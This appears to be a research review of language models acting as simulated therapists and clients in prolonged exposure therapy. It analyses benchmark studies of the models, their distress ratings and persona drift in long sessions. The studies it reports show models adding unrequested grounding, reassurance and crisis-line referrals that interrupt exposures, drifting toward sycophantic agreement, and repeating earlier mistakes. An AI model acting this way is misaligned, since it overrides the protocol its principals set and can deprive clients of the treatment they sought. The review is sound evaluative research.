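| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.06 |

Excluding empty replies, the judges gave a zero for appropriateness 866 times. The most common reason was premature grounding, with 173 cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 162 for Qwen and 139 for Gemini. In another 274 cases, including 139 from Gemini and two from Sonnet, a model inserted a crisis line or emergency services into the exercise. Gemini also mistook the memory for a present emergency in 49 cases. The averages are consistent only if each "case" is one judge's verdict, so a single bad reply can count up to three times.

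One client was reliving a car accident, frozen in the wreck and facing oncoming traffic. The protocol-following reply was "SUDS level?" Qwen told the client that they were safe in the room and should breathe in slowly through the nose. Gemini asked the client to press their feet against the floor, and to contact emergency services if they couldn't keep themselves safe. When another client recalled being held hostage and hearing sirens, Gemini told the client to obey the authorities at the scene.

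Sonnet avoided these mistakes but made a subtler one. A client described lying curled up after a sexual assault, feeling like nothing. Sonnet replied that the shame belonged to what had happened and not to who the client was. Like the "powerful insight" remark, this is an interpretation in the middle of the exposure, even if it may be exactly what the client needs to conclude. The reply scored a perfect 1.00 for appropriateness, although one judge noted that strict PE would normally leave such statements until later. The appropriateness score was therefore much better at detecting early grounding than early reflection.

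BN and colleagues couldn't settle the question of reassurance either. They had a separate criterion for false reassurance, but the judges agreed on it no more often than chance would predict. They also counted the phrase "you are safe", which they call a protocol violation, and found it in 34% to 42% of replies from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini. Yet their 2025 prompt for reinforcing comments gives "you're safe here" as an appropriate example, as Rothbaum does. Sonnet used the phrase in about a third of its replies and still averaged 0.91 for appropriateness, so the judges must have accepted it most of the time.

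#### How steep is the fall?

BN and colleagues describe the drop at imminent risk as a "crisis cliff", but it is based on six turns. With three judges, each average in that column comes from 18 verdicts, and GPT-OSS-20B's 0.22 is what four approvals out of 18 would give. The paper also prints a second set of figures for the same six turns, in which Sonnet scores 0.33 for appropriateness instead of 0.72. On those figures Sonnet falls almost as far as the others, and the paper doesn't explain why the two sets differ.

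The severity labels are doubtful too. Imminent risk is supposed to mean acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the hostage memory has that label even though the client is describing a past event. GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistake as Gemini and treated a frightening memory as a present danger. If so, the four levels partly measure how frightening the story is. But if some of the six clients were suicidal, a good therapist might have stopped the exposure, and low fidelity would be the right result.

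The 175 crisis-adjacent turns are better evidence. On those turns, between 38% and 52% of the judges' verdicts were unfavourable for three of the models, which is a serious failure rate but not a sudden collapse in performance. Fidelity was also mediocre on routine turns, where there was no crisis to trigger a failure.

The models' scores depend heavily on the judge. On the same replies, Opus gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, and no clinician checked either set of scores. The 250 turns also come from all stages of the dataset, including orientation and processing, where a reflection or a calming word may be acceptable. BN and colleagues don't report scores by stage, so the rate of interruption during imaginal exposure is unknown.

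#### Is safety training to blame?

BN and colleagues' central claim is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leads models to soothe distress and mention crisis lines, both of which conflict with exposure. RLHF trains a model on people's preferences among its answers, and developers use it to make models helpful and safe.

That is plausible, and the crisis lines in particular look like a product of safety training. But the study can't isolate the cause because it includes no model without safety training. Comparing one model before and after that training, using the same turns and instructions, would test this.

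Other explanations are possible. Grounding is common advice for people upset by traumatic memories, so a model could have learned it from ordinary text before its safety training. Gemini's instructions to the hostage seem to come at least partly from a failure to understand the situation. The dataset may also have influenced the models, since its prompts told Claude to use grounding as a supportive intervention, and earlier therapist lines could have served as examples.

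The biggest gap is probably that BN and colleagues don't report the instructions they gave the models in the PE test. They do report them for a second test, on cognitive restructuring, an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in which the client challenges an unhelpful thought. There, they told the models to stay in the therapist's role and leave out crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. On 146 ordinary exercises, the judges flagged safety insertions in less than 1% of cases for every model. If the PE instructions had no such rule, adding one might have prevented many of the 274 insertions.

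The researchers then added distress to 29 of the CBT exercises, for example by having the client mention thoughts of self-harm. Qwen and Gemini were almost unaffected. Sonnet's overall score fell from 0.96 to 0.84, mainly because it added safety check-ins, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 0.93 to 0.74 because it left exercises unfinished. BN and colleagues conclude that the models ranked in the same order as in PE, but Sonnet was the best of the four in PE and third here. Sonnet's check-ins also may not have been a fault, since a client who has just mentioned hurting herself would probably expect a therapist to ask about it.

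The study gives good reason to expect that current models, at least without careful instructions, will often calm a PE client who should stay with the memory. It doesn't establish that safety training causes this, and the harm in its title is a prediction because the study involved no clients.

### Moving too fast in other kinds of support

Two other research groups found timing problems in 2026, though neither studied PE. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked at ruptures, moments when the relationship between client and therapist becomes strained. They wrote 21 short chatbot conversations containing a rupture, such as a client rejecting an exercise or complaining about the lack of progress. ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 each wrote the next reply. Twenty-two mental health experts, some still in training, each rated the replies to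 seven conversations.

The average rating was 2.99 out of 5. The experts' most common complaint was that the models acknowledged the problem and then went straight to solutions. Several experts would also have started with validation, but would then have asked open questions to find out what was wrong. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations. One expert objected that a reply was still pushing a client to commit to a practice schedule when the client wanted to give more background.

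The models picked the researchers' label for the type of rupture in at least 90% of conversations, compared with 56% for the experts. A model can evidently name a clinical situation and still respond to it too quickly, so teaching it the definition of imaginal exposure is less likely to be enough. However, the format may have put the models at a disadvantage, because each had to choose one strategy and write one reply, while the experts could describe several steps. The complaint also comes from interviews, so there is no rate to compare with other studies.

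Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) measured rates of premature advice in *Remembering Is Not Enough*. They built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. In most simulations, the user went through a crisis halfway, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The researchers classified each piece of advice from the assistant, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, by whether it suited the user's stage of recovery. Advice was premature if it came too early for that stage, for example by proposing long-term habits to someone who was still in acute distress and hadn't asked for them.

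When the user never mentioned the crisis again, 20.8% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 14.9% when the user brought it up again. To check whether the crisis itself made a difference, Min and colleagues compared the conversations that followed a crisis with calm stretches of the same simulations, excluding turns in which the user was in acute crisis. The rate of premature advice was 7.4% after a crisis and 2.3% in the calm stretches. It was highest, at 18.4%, when the user's recovery had stalled.

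These results support a broad worry about timing, but they don't apply directly to PE. Min and colleagues count immediate calming as the correct response to a user in acute crisis, so a model that scored well on their measure might interrupt a PE client with a breathing exercise at the worst moment. Their study covers only one assistant, and all its simulated users are derived from 22 people.

### Does interrupting an exposure do harm?

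The case against interrupting depends on why exposure works. PE is based on emotional processing theory, in which "processing" means a change in the fear itself, not the discussion at the end of the session. In this theory, a trauma leaves a network of links between sights, sensations, reactions and beliefs, only some of which are realistic. Training handouts from UNC (2018) give the example of a survivor of chronic sexual abuse, for whom a ceiling fan and the smell of sweat are linked to shame, an urge to escape and the thought "I deserved it".

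To change the unrealistic links, the client first has to activate the network and then take in information that doesn't fit it. Kognito therefore tells therapists that anxiety during imaginal exposure is useful. An important piece of new information is habituation, the decline in distress that comes from staying with the memory. Kognito's *Presenting a Rationale for Imaginal Exposure* lists it among the reasons to give patients, along with putting the memory in order and separating the memory from the event itself. BN and colleagues rely on the same account when they write that early reflection disrupts habituation, but they present no data on this.

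Inhibitory learning theory is newer, and UNC's handouts note that it wasn't part of the original model. It holds that exposure teaches the client a second association, such as "I can remember this and nothing terrible happens", which competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. The client improves when the new association usually overrides the old one. The learning is strongest when the client expects something bad and it doesn't happen. A fall in distress during the session is welcome but not essential.

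Suppose the woman in the car-crash example is convinced that she will lose her mind if her retelling reaches the impact. On the habituation account, she benefits most if the impact has become less distressing by the third or fourth retelling. What matters most on the inhibitory account is that she reaches the impact without losing her mind, even if she still rates her distress at 80.

Both theories count against grounding her just before the van hits. If exposure works through habituation, she doesn't learn that distress passes without help. If it works by disproving her prediction, she never tests the prediction, or she credits the breathing exercise for the result. Telling her in advance that nothing can hurt her might also weaken the surprise. The theories are less clear about a brief "powerful insight". It reduces emotional engagement somewhat, which is a loss on the habituation account,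 but it matters little on the inhibitory account if she returns to the memory and reaches the impact.

PE trainers already draw on both ideas. When distress hasn't fallen, Rothbaum suggests telling the patient that she feared she couldn't tolerate it, but she did. Kognito advises telling patients that anxiety commonly stays high through the first few sessions.

#### Adherence and outcomes

Therapists interrupt partly because they worry that reliving a trauma will make the client worse. In *Si Se Puede*, an article on PE with Latinx survivors of sexual assault, Garcia, Colombo Eiff and colleagues report that research hasn't supported this fear. That is a good reason for therapists to tolerate distress, but it isn't evidence about what happens when they interrupt.

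The evidence for PE comes from testing the whole treatment, so it doesn't separate the effect of the therapist's silence during the retelling from that of the homework, the repeated exposures or the discussion afterwards. Neither the 2025 comparison nor the 2026 study followed any clients, and in the earlier paper BN and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess effectiveness or clinical outcomes. In psychotherapy more generally, closer adherence to a manual hasn't been reliably associated with better results. This is hard to interpret because therapists often depart from the manual when a client is already struggling, and the most rigid therapist isn't necessarily the most skilful.

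Premature processing breaks the PE protocol. It is also reasonable to infer from theory that it leaves clients with more symptoms, though the inference is stronger for repeated grounding than for a single kind remark.

#### When to ease off or stop

PE therapists sometimes reduce the intensity of an exposure. If a client becomes too distressed to learn, Rothbaum has the client open her eyes or switch to the past tense. The exposure continues, but with more distance from the memory. Rothbaum thinks most clients don't need this.

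She also tells patients to keep one foot in the memory and the other in her office, so some awareness of the present is part of the exposure. A client who stops responding, or who acts as if the attack were happening in the room, has lost that awareness, and the therapist should ground her. The therapist should also stop if the client withdraws her consent, has symptoms that suggest a medical emergency, or discloses that she intends to kill herself, because these are present problems that need attention before the exposure does.

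A model working from text will find this distinction difficult because the client is following instructions to describe the past in the present tense. "I can't breathe" could describe the memory or what is happening to her in the session. Because a model can't look at her, as a human therapist can, it has to ask. The SUDS request already included in PE is suitable because it is about how distressed the client feels now, in the session. Before marking a calming remark as an error, a rater should check whether the therapist had asked and what the client answered.

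## Misapplied distress ratings: numbers that look right and mean little

A distress rating is useful only if the number means something to both the client and the therapist. In PE, much of that meaning comes from work they did together in an earlier session. A model can write "SUDS?" and "85" at regular points in a script without any of that work, and the exchange will still look correct.

### How therapists collect and read the ratings

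Joseph Wolpe and Arnold Lazarus introduced SUDS in 1966. They asked the patient to let 100 stand for the worst anxiety she had experienced or could imagine and 0 for absolute calm, and then to rate herself at that moment (Mattera and Zaboski, *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale*, 2025). Wolpe later gave each range a general description, with 40 to 60 meaning severe anxiety. PE therapists use the client's own anchors instead. The woman in the car-crash example might choose reading in bed for 0, a job interview for 50, the night her father was in intensive care for 75 and the crash for 100.

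The therapist first uses the scale to plan homework. In the checklists by Sherrill and colleagues, the client rates each situation on her list of things she avoids and starts with those she rates between about 40 and 60. She stays in the situation until her distress has halved or 45 minutes to an hour have passed, and records her distress before, afterwards and at its worst. In the final session she rates the same list again.

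During imaginal exposure, the therapist keeps each request short. He asks "What's your number?", she answers "85", and he asks "What's happening now?" From about the fifth session he also asks how vivid the memory is. That can help him interpret a low rating, since a 30 when she sees the van clearly is different from a 30 when she can barely picture the road.

The therapist reads the client's ratings as a series, alongside her story. He can see which moments distress her most, and whether the same moment distresses her less on the third telling. If the numbers stay low, he can make the next telling more intense, and if she is overwhelmed, he can ease off. Emory trainees learn to present either result as good news afterwards. A fall shows that distress passes, and a rating that stays high shows that the client is connecting with the memory. When the soldier in Emory's sample transcript finishes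 at about 60, the therapist asks how it was and doesn't comment on the number.

### Seven kinds of error

BN and colleagues did not describe what the therapist did wrong in their one labelled example, so none of the errors below comes from their annotations. Each one breaks a protocol rule or defeats the purpose of the rating.

| Error | What it might look like in the car-crash session | Basis |
|---|---|---|
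| No anchors | "Give me a number from 0 to 100," to a client who has never discussed the scale | Rule: set anchors in the second session |
| Wrong interval | The therapist asks after every few sentences, or only at the end | Rule: ask about every five minutes |
| Rating supplied by the therapist | "You must be at about 90 now." | Purpose: the scale records the client's own judgement |
| Request that becomes a discussion | "Why 80 and not 70?" | Rule: a quick rating without leaving the image |
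| Number that contradicts the story | "I can't breathe, I'm going to die," followed by "about 20" | Purpose: the rating should reflect her distress |
| Fall that is too smooth | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, whatever is happening in the memory | Purpose: the series should follow the retelling |
| Rating that changes nothing | She says 15 throughout, and the therapist neither prompts for more detail nor mentions it afterwards | Purpose: ratings guide the exposure and the discussion |

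A reviewer can identify some of these errors from a few lines. When the therapist suggests 90 and the client agrees, he has chosen the rating for her, so the error is also role drift. Asking why she chose 80 makes her step back and analyse her reaction while the van is still approaching.

The *Thousand Voices* prompt for SUDS monitoring practically instructs the model to write that kind of discussion. BN and colleagues specify that the therapist should respond to changes in the ratings with "curiosity and support", and that the client should describe her emotions and physical sensations and speak elaborately. The prompt also has the therapist encourage her to stay engaged, but it doesn't mention a quick answer.

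Contradictions need more care, because real clients produce them too. A client may give a low number because she feels numb, or because she wants the therapist to think she is coping. The therapist makes a mistake only if he ignores the mismatch. In a script, the mismatch may instead be an inconsistency in the model's output. The dataset's program can assign dissociation to a client, so the case profile may show whether there was a reason for a calm number beside a terrified description.

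The hardest misuse to spot is a distress rating that has no effect on the session, because a PE therapist should usually note the number and move on. A reviewer has to read to the end of the session to find out whether the therapist used the rating.

### Same start, same end

In this invented example, the woman retells the crash four times in 40 minutes. For simplicity, the therapist always asks for a rating as she describes the van hitting.

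| Minute | Point in the retelling | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First retelling begins | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | Impact | 95 | 60 |
| 10 | Second retelling begins | 75 | 60 |
| 15 | Impact | 95 | 55 |
| 20 | Third retelling begins | 70 | 55 |
| 25 | Impact | 85 | 50 |
| 30 | Fourth retelling begins | 55 | 45 |
| 35 | Impact | 70 | 45 |
| 40 | End | 40 | 40 |

Both series fall by 25 points from start to end. In Series A, her distress rises at every impact, but her ratings there are 95, 95, 85 and 70. The therapist can see that the impact is the hotspot and that it has become less distressing. In Series B, the rating never rises, even when the van hits. If a real client gave these numbers, the therapist would want to know whether she was skipping over the impact or telling him what she thought he wanted to hear. In a generated script, the rating most likely never rises because the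 model learned that distress should fall.

The start-to-end difference can't distinguish Series A from Series B because it uses only the first and last ratings and discards the other seven. BN and colleagues define their "SUDS Progression" measure as the change in reported distress across the session, and they found no significant difference between real and synthetic sessions on this measure. If they calculated the change by subtracting the last rating from the first, Series A and Series B would get the same score.

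Measuring the fall from the highest rating to the lowest one after it works better here. Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues (2022) used this formula in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*. It gives 55 points for Series A and 25 for Series B. In the study's first exposure, 31 of 110 patients reached their lowest rating before the end and their ratings then rose again, so subtracting the final rating would have recorded a smaller fall for them.

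But a model could pass this test by adding one high number near the start. No formula that uses the ratings alone can show whether they fit the story.

### Five minutes on the page

A plain transcript doesn't show how much time passes between lines. If a model writes a script in which distress ratings are requested five minutes apart, nothing in the text shows whether the requests should be separated by three lines or thirty.

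Word counts give a rough idea of elapsed time. In the *Thousand Voices* dialogues, exchanges during the exposure phase peaked at an average of about 60 words. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, five minutes would take at least twelve such exchanges, and a therapist who asked for a rating every four exchanges would be asking about every minute and a half. However, a client who is crying or struggling to speak says fewer words in the same time, so nobody can convert words into minutes with much confidence. BN and colleagues also removed pauses, one of the few signs of elapsed time, from both the real and synthetic sessions before comparing them.

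The retellings may be too short. Two Llama 3 models that can process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 words, rated 489 of the 500 cases. If they received all six dialogues of a case at once, each of those cases contained at most about 40 minutes of speech, but the imaginal exposure alone should last 30 to 45 minutes.

Without times, a rater can't tell whether a session meets the checklist items on monitoring SUDS about every five minutes and on the length of the exposure. Timestamps solve this for a recorded session. Researchers could also have a model write a time beside each line, but the times would be made up, and a reviewer would still have to judge whether the speech between them was plausible. When a trainee practises with a simulated client, real time passes, but the client model has no information about how much unless the software includes the time in its input.

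### Separating the ratings from the retelling

*Thousand Voices* has separate dialogues for SUDS monitoring and imaginal exposure. BN and colleagues expected the two to show similar emotional intensity, but that wouldn't tie a particular rating to a particular moment. Joining the dialogues afterwards wouldn't help, because the client would finish one retelling and then give ratings for another.

The prompt for the full exposure also asks for SUDS monitoring, so a single case can contain two sets of ratings for what should be the same retelling. Nothing in the prompts keeps them consistent, so the client could peak at 95 in one dialogue and 70 in the other.

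None of the six prompts includes an instruction for the therapist to set or recall anchors, and the case profiles also lack them: they include a client's age, occupation and symptoms but no experience that stands for 50 or 75. Unless the model invented anchors unprompted, a 75 in these scripts doesn't refer to anything in the client's life. Adding four anchor experiences to each profile would be an easy improvement, but writing the ratings and the retelling together would help more.

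### What an 80 measures

Even a rating that a therapist collects correctly can be hard to interpret. Mattera and Zaboski point out that Wolpe and Lazarus asked patients about anxiety but also recommended the scale for guilt and rejection. Clinicians also differ in whether they ask about the client's distress now or at the worst moment of the exposure.

Mattera and Zaboski illustrate the problem with a vignette about a patient who fears contamination and keeps rating his distress at 80 while touching a dirty object. His clinician follows a common rule of thumb and waits for the rating to halve, but it doesn't. On questioning, the patient turns out to be frustrated with himself and convinced that the treatment will never work, so his rating, though sincere, has little to do with contamination.

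The review finds three studies that tested the scale's validity directly:

| Study | Participants | Main correlations with SUDS |
|---|---|---|
| Thyer and colleagues, 1984 | 20 students watching a video of a surgical cut into a vein | Heart rate and finger temperature, both significant |
| Kim and colleagues, 2008 | 61 patients at a trauma clinic | Current anxiety 0.31; depression 0.28; lasting anxiety 0.21 |
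| Tanner, 2012 | 182 hospital patients | Clinicians' ratings of overall functioning −0.44 |

The students may have felt more disgust than anxiety. Kim and colleagues counted the 0.28 correlation as evidence that SUDS agrees with related measures and the 0.21 correlation as evidence that it differs from lasting anxiety, because only the first was statistically significant. The two figures are too close to support opposite conclusions. Mattera and Zaboski conclude that correlations can't establish what the scale measures without a clear definition of distress.

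That criticism is fair, but it matters less for the way PE uses the scale. Questionnaires on depression or lasting anxiety cover much more than a single moment, so their modest correlations with SUDS aren't surprising. A PE therapist also mostly compares one client's ratings with each other, using personal anchors that stay the same. Mattera and Zaboski think such anchors might make the ratings clearer and call for research to test this.

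They also advise clinicians to ask which thoughts and feelings lie behind a rating. In PE, the therapist should wait to ask this until the client has opened her eyes, or the request for a rating will become a discussion.

Physiological measures aren't a simple check on distress ratings, because the two don't always change together. In *Subjective, physiological activation and habituation, and response to written trauma narrative exposure*, Howell, Myers and Mellman (2018) had 29 people with PTSD write about their trauma in four half-hour sessions. Their symptoms and distress ratings improved, but their physiological arousal did not habituate. In a later PTSD study, *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*, peak distress and the heart-rate response to a trauma script both fell after an exposure session, but the skin-conductance response didn't.

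### Does a fall within the session predict recovery?

On the evidence, a fall in distress over the course of treatment matters more than one within a single session. *Public speaking anxiety decreases within repeated virtual reality training sessions* describes a PTSD study in which van Minnen and Foa compared 30-minute imaginal exposures (32 patients) with 60-minute ones (60 patients). The groups differed in how much their distress fell within sessions, but it fell equally from one session to the next, and PTSD symptoms dropped significantly in both groups.

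Bluett and colleagues found in 2014 that patients whose distress fell during PE had fewer PTSD symptoms at the end. This is a correlation, and a patient recovering for any reason will probably find the memory easier to revisit. Mattera and Zaboski also cite research in which changes in SUDS predicted the later severity of OCD, so the ratings have some value as a guide to progress.

Peak distress may matter less than therapists fear. In *Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy*, Buccellato, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared 96 military patients who worked only on their worst trauma with 89 who started with their third-worst and worked up. Peak ratings for the worst trauma averaged 88.1 in the first group and 75.2 in the second. Treatment success and completion did not differ significantly between the two programmes. The programmes also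 differed in other ways, such as support from a spouse or friend, so the trial can't isolate the effect of a lower peak.

The graduated group's ratings show how much context affects distress ratings. These patients gave their third-worst memory an average peak of 74.6, almost the same as their worst. They had already practised on two other memories before reaching the worst one, so the similar ratings don't mean that the memories were equally bad to begin with.

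Emory's trainers tell therapists disheartened by a lack of change to look for other gains, such as more confidence or less self-blame. The *Thousand Voices* dialogues follow a fixed emotional arc, with distress peaking during the exposure and falling through processing. A trainee who learned from them might expect every session to end in relief and conclude that a session that ended with a distress rating of 80 had failed.

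A fall in distress within a session only weakly predicts recovery, so a single late or missing rating probably does a client little harm. Acting on a meaningless rating is more dangerous, for example when a therapist ends the exposure because a client who has gone numb reports a 20.

### Numbers that aren't SUDS

Simulations also produce other scores that are easy to confuse with SUDS. For the *Thousand Voices* benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the emotional intensity of each dialogue from 1 to 10. These scores are an observer's judgement of a whole dialogue, made by the same model that wrote it, whereas a SUDS rating is the client's own judgement of a moment. Multiplying Claude's scores by ten would therefore not convert them to SUDS ratings, although Buccellato and colleagues could reasonably do this for the five patients in the military trial who preferred to rate themselves from 0 to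 10.

A simulated client can also fill in a symptom questionnaire. On the PTSD Checklist, which PE patients complete at every session, the client rates how much each of 20 symptoms has bothered them over a period such as the past month. Plausible answers would show that a model can keep a set of symptoms consistent with a persona, but not that the same client would give the impact a higher distress rating than the drive before it.

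Even when a simulated client gives a SUDS rating in the proper form, a reviewer can check it only against her anchors, her earlier ratings and what she says, because there is no separate record of her distress. Researchers could test the ratings more strongly by giving the simulator a hidden distress level that changes with the story, much as PatientAct does with trust, and comparing the client's spoken ratings with it.

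## How errors build up in long sessions

A simulated client can begin a session frightened and evasive and be calm and cooperative half an hour later, although nothing the therapist did explains the change. This is persona drift, in which a model playing a character gradually loses its assigned traits or behaviour. A therapist model can also drift from its protocol, and each speaker's mistakes stay in the transcript that both continue from.

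Long sessions may make the three errors more frequent and harder to undo, but the errors can also appear in short ones. BN and colleagues found premature processing even in single replies.

### What changes as a dialogue grows

For every reply, a chat model processes its instructions and the conversation so far as a single text, usually with no separate memory of its role. Suppose a therapist model starts with 500 words of instructions, and the two speakers together produce 150 words a minute. The instructions make up 40% of the text after five minutes, 10% after half an hour and less than 4% after 90 minutes.

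Recent turns also shape the next one. Developers first train language models to predict how a text continues, so several exchanges of warm, reflective talk make another warm, reflective line more likely, even if the instructions call for near silence. An early lapse can therefore make later ones more likely. Suppose the therapist in the car-crash example praises the client's "powerful insight" at minute six, and she thanks him and explains it further. The transcript now includes the therapist rewarding reflection during the exposure and the client enjoying it. When she pauses at minute 15, another compliment fits this pattern better than "What's happening now?"

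The model also has to infer which phase the session is in. If a client says "I always have to be in control" during the retelling, the therapist should guide them back to the memory, but if they say it half an hour later, during processing, the therapist should ask an open question. The model can infer the phase only from the wording, and every reflective exchange during the retelling makes the text look more like processing.

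Long sessions would contain more errors even if one error never led to another, because they contain more replies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that if each reply is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *t* correct replies in a row is *p*ᵗ. That chance falls to a level *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* replies. A therapist model that gets 99% of its replies right therefore has about an even chance of giving 69 correct replies in a row. To show that errors lead to more errors, a study has to find that the error rate per reply rises during the session.

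### Drift and its suspected causes

In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues measured drift by having the open-weight model LLaMA-2-70B chat with itself. The model drifted significantly within eight rounds, according to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Li and colleagues suspected the cause was what *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) calls attention decay. When a language model produces a word, its attention mechanism gives a weight to each earlier word, and the weights add up to one. As the conversation grows, this total is spread over more words, and the instructions may end up with too little weight to control the reply.

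Attention decay would help explain why drift often starts early, because the instructions' share of the text falls fastest in the first few minutes, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas under fixed constraints, sometimes with prompts that put pressure on them. Gemini Flash-Lite could still recall the constraints after each of the first five turns. Under pressure, it still broke them in 42% of runs at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5, while GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21%. Flash-Lite's adherence also fell in one step, whereas a slow loss of attention should produce a gradual decline.

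Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the internal activity of three open-weight models. They found a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters, then tracked the models' positions along it through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code, but moved away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply.

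For a PE therapist, this would mean that a client's plea for comfort at minute 40 could matter more than the previous 39 minutes. Simulated clients tend to become more like assistants, but the models Lu and colleagues studied became less like them. Those models were given no role to play, so one theory may not explain both kinds of drift.

Leins and colleagues also mention sycophancy, the tendency of models to produce agreeable replies, as a possible cause. It could explain why a client gradually stops resisting, but their experiment didn't test sycophancy or attention decay.

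### How an early lapse becomes a precedent

The clearest evidence that earlier mistakes serve as precedents for new ones comes from an arithmetic task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, making some histories entirely correct and planting a chosen share of mistakes in others. With a correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted mistakes rose, even though the histories were the same length. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals don't explain the drop.

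Other studies find similar copying. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing mistakes in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes. With four options and a single earlier mistake, a wrong answer picked at random would repeat it a third of the time. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) gives a likely reason: models imitate their own earlier replies as if these were worked examples, more strongly when the history is longer.

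The same tendency could be useful. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stuck to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was good as when it was bad. Researchers could therefore write the first few therapist replies by hand, in proper PE style, for the model to follow, though nobody has tested this in PE.

Removing a bad precedent is much harder. In the arithmetic task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. A therapist model can't leave its earlier replies out of its reasoning, because the client has already responded to them and the model has to continue from there.

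Asking a model to check itself isn't reliable either. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models attempted a number puzzle after seeing a wrong draft. Some models' performance partly recovered once they had identified the draft as wrong. But GPT-OSS-20B, which BN and colleagues also tested in their exposure test, still did much worse after correctly rejecting the draft.

Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the history helped models that didn't reason, but mistakes in their task couldn't have lasting effects on a surrounding environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) addresses AI agents acting in an environment where errors can persist. A therapy dialogue has a comparable problem. If researchers delete the therapist's compliment but leave the client's thanks, the next reply has to continue a conversation that no longer makes sense. To avoid this,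 they would have to regenerate everything from the lapse onward.

### Simulated students who lose their symptoms

Leins and colleagues tested how quickly models lose an assigned character and whether prompts can help them keep it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played two students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), one with strong symptoms and one with moderate symptoms, telling a friend about their school day. DeepSeek also played the friend, who asked short, interested questions. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations, each with 14 turns by the student and 14 by the friend.

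After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's behaviour in those turns on 18 ADHD symptoms, each from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54. In the 200 conversations without correction, the mean score fell from 27.5 at the first checkpoint to 7.6 at the seventh.

The score fell fastest at the beginning. From the second checkpoint onwards, it fell by about 2.39 points per checkpoint, or about 12 points over five intervals. The total loss was about 20 points, so the score fell by roughly 8 points between turns 4 and 8. The figures would not include any loss within the first four turns, because the first rating already covers those turns.

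Something other than drift may explain part of the fall in scores. The judges saw only the latest four turns, so a simulated student who described her missing homework at the start and later talked about a group project could get a lower score even if her character hadn't changed. Real students with ADHD might also mention fewer difficulties as a chat goes on, and the study has no human conversations for comparison. The four judges agreed closely, but Leins and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the ratings valid.

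#### What slowed the decline

In the other 1,000 conversations, the researchers inserted a hidden message before some of the student's replies. The message was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, the complete persona description, or an instruction about the behaviour that had changed. To produce the instruction, a separate model compared each symptom's latest rating with its rating at the first checkpoint and wrote two to four sentences of advice. If the student had become too attentive, for example, the advice might be to lose track of a question.

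In some conversations, the message appeared on a fixed schedule, after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. In others, it appeared when the score differed from the first score by about 4.3 points.

| Correction | Timing | Reduction in later decline | Mean score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Reminder | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Reminder | Triggered | 27% | 10.6 |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
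| Whole persona | Triggered | 38% | 12.9 |
| Instruction naming the drifted behaviour | Triggered | 87% | 18.9 |

The percentages refer to the rate of decline after the second checkpoint, when the corrections could begin to work. The scores of students who received the specific instructions still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, mostly before the first correction. Over the whole conversation, their scores fell about 60% less than those of students without corrections. Starting the corrections before turn 8 would probably work better.

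Triggered corrections had no clear overall advantage over scheduled ones. Across all the conversations combined, repeating the whole persona worked better than a reminder, but the difference wasn't statistically significant within either symptom level alone. For students with moderate symptoms, reminders weren't significantly better than no correction. A vague instruction to stay in character may be too weak to preserve a subtle persona.

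The 87% is impressive but probably overstates how well the method works. The model that wrote the instructions worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so it could improve the score without making the student more convincing. The model also aimed to restore the behaviour seen at the first checkpoint, even if that behaviour was already a poor match for the persona. Because the instructions combined several kinds of information, the study can't show which kind helped.

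Each hidden message applied to one reply and then disappeared, and its effect seems to have faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, students who had the whole persona repeated gained an average of 0.82 points across intervals between checkpoints that included a message, and lost 5.19 points across intervals that didn't. Students given reminders lost 0.55 and 4.77 points respectively. The intervals without a message include the steep initial fall, which exaggerates the contrast. In separate runs, increasing the number of messages from three to five raised the final score only slightly, from 13.2 to 13.6 for the whole persona and from 10.9 to 12.2 for reminders.

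### From 28 turns to a therapy session

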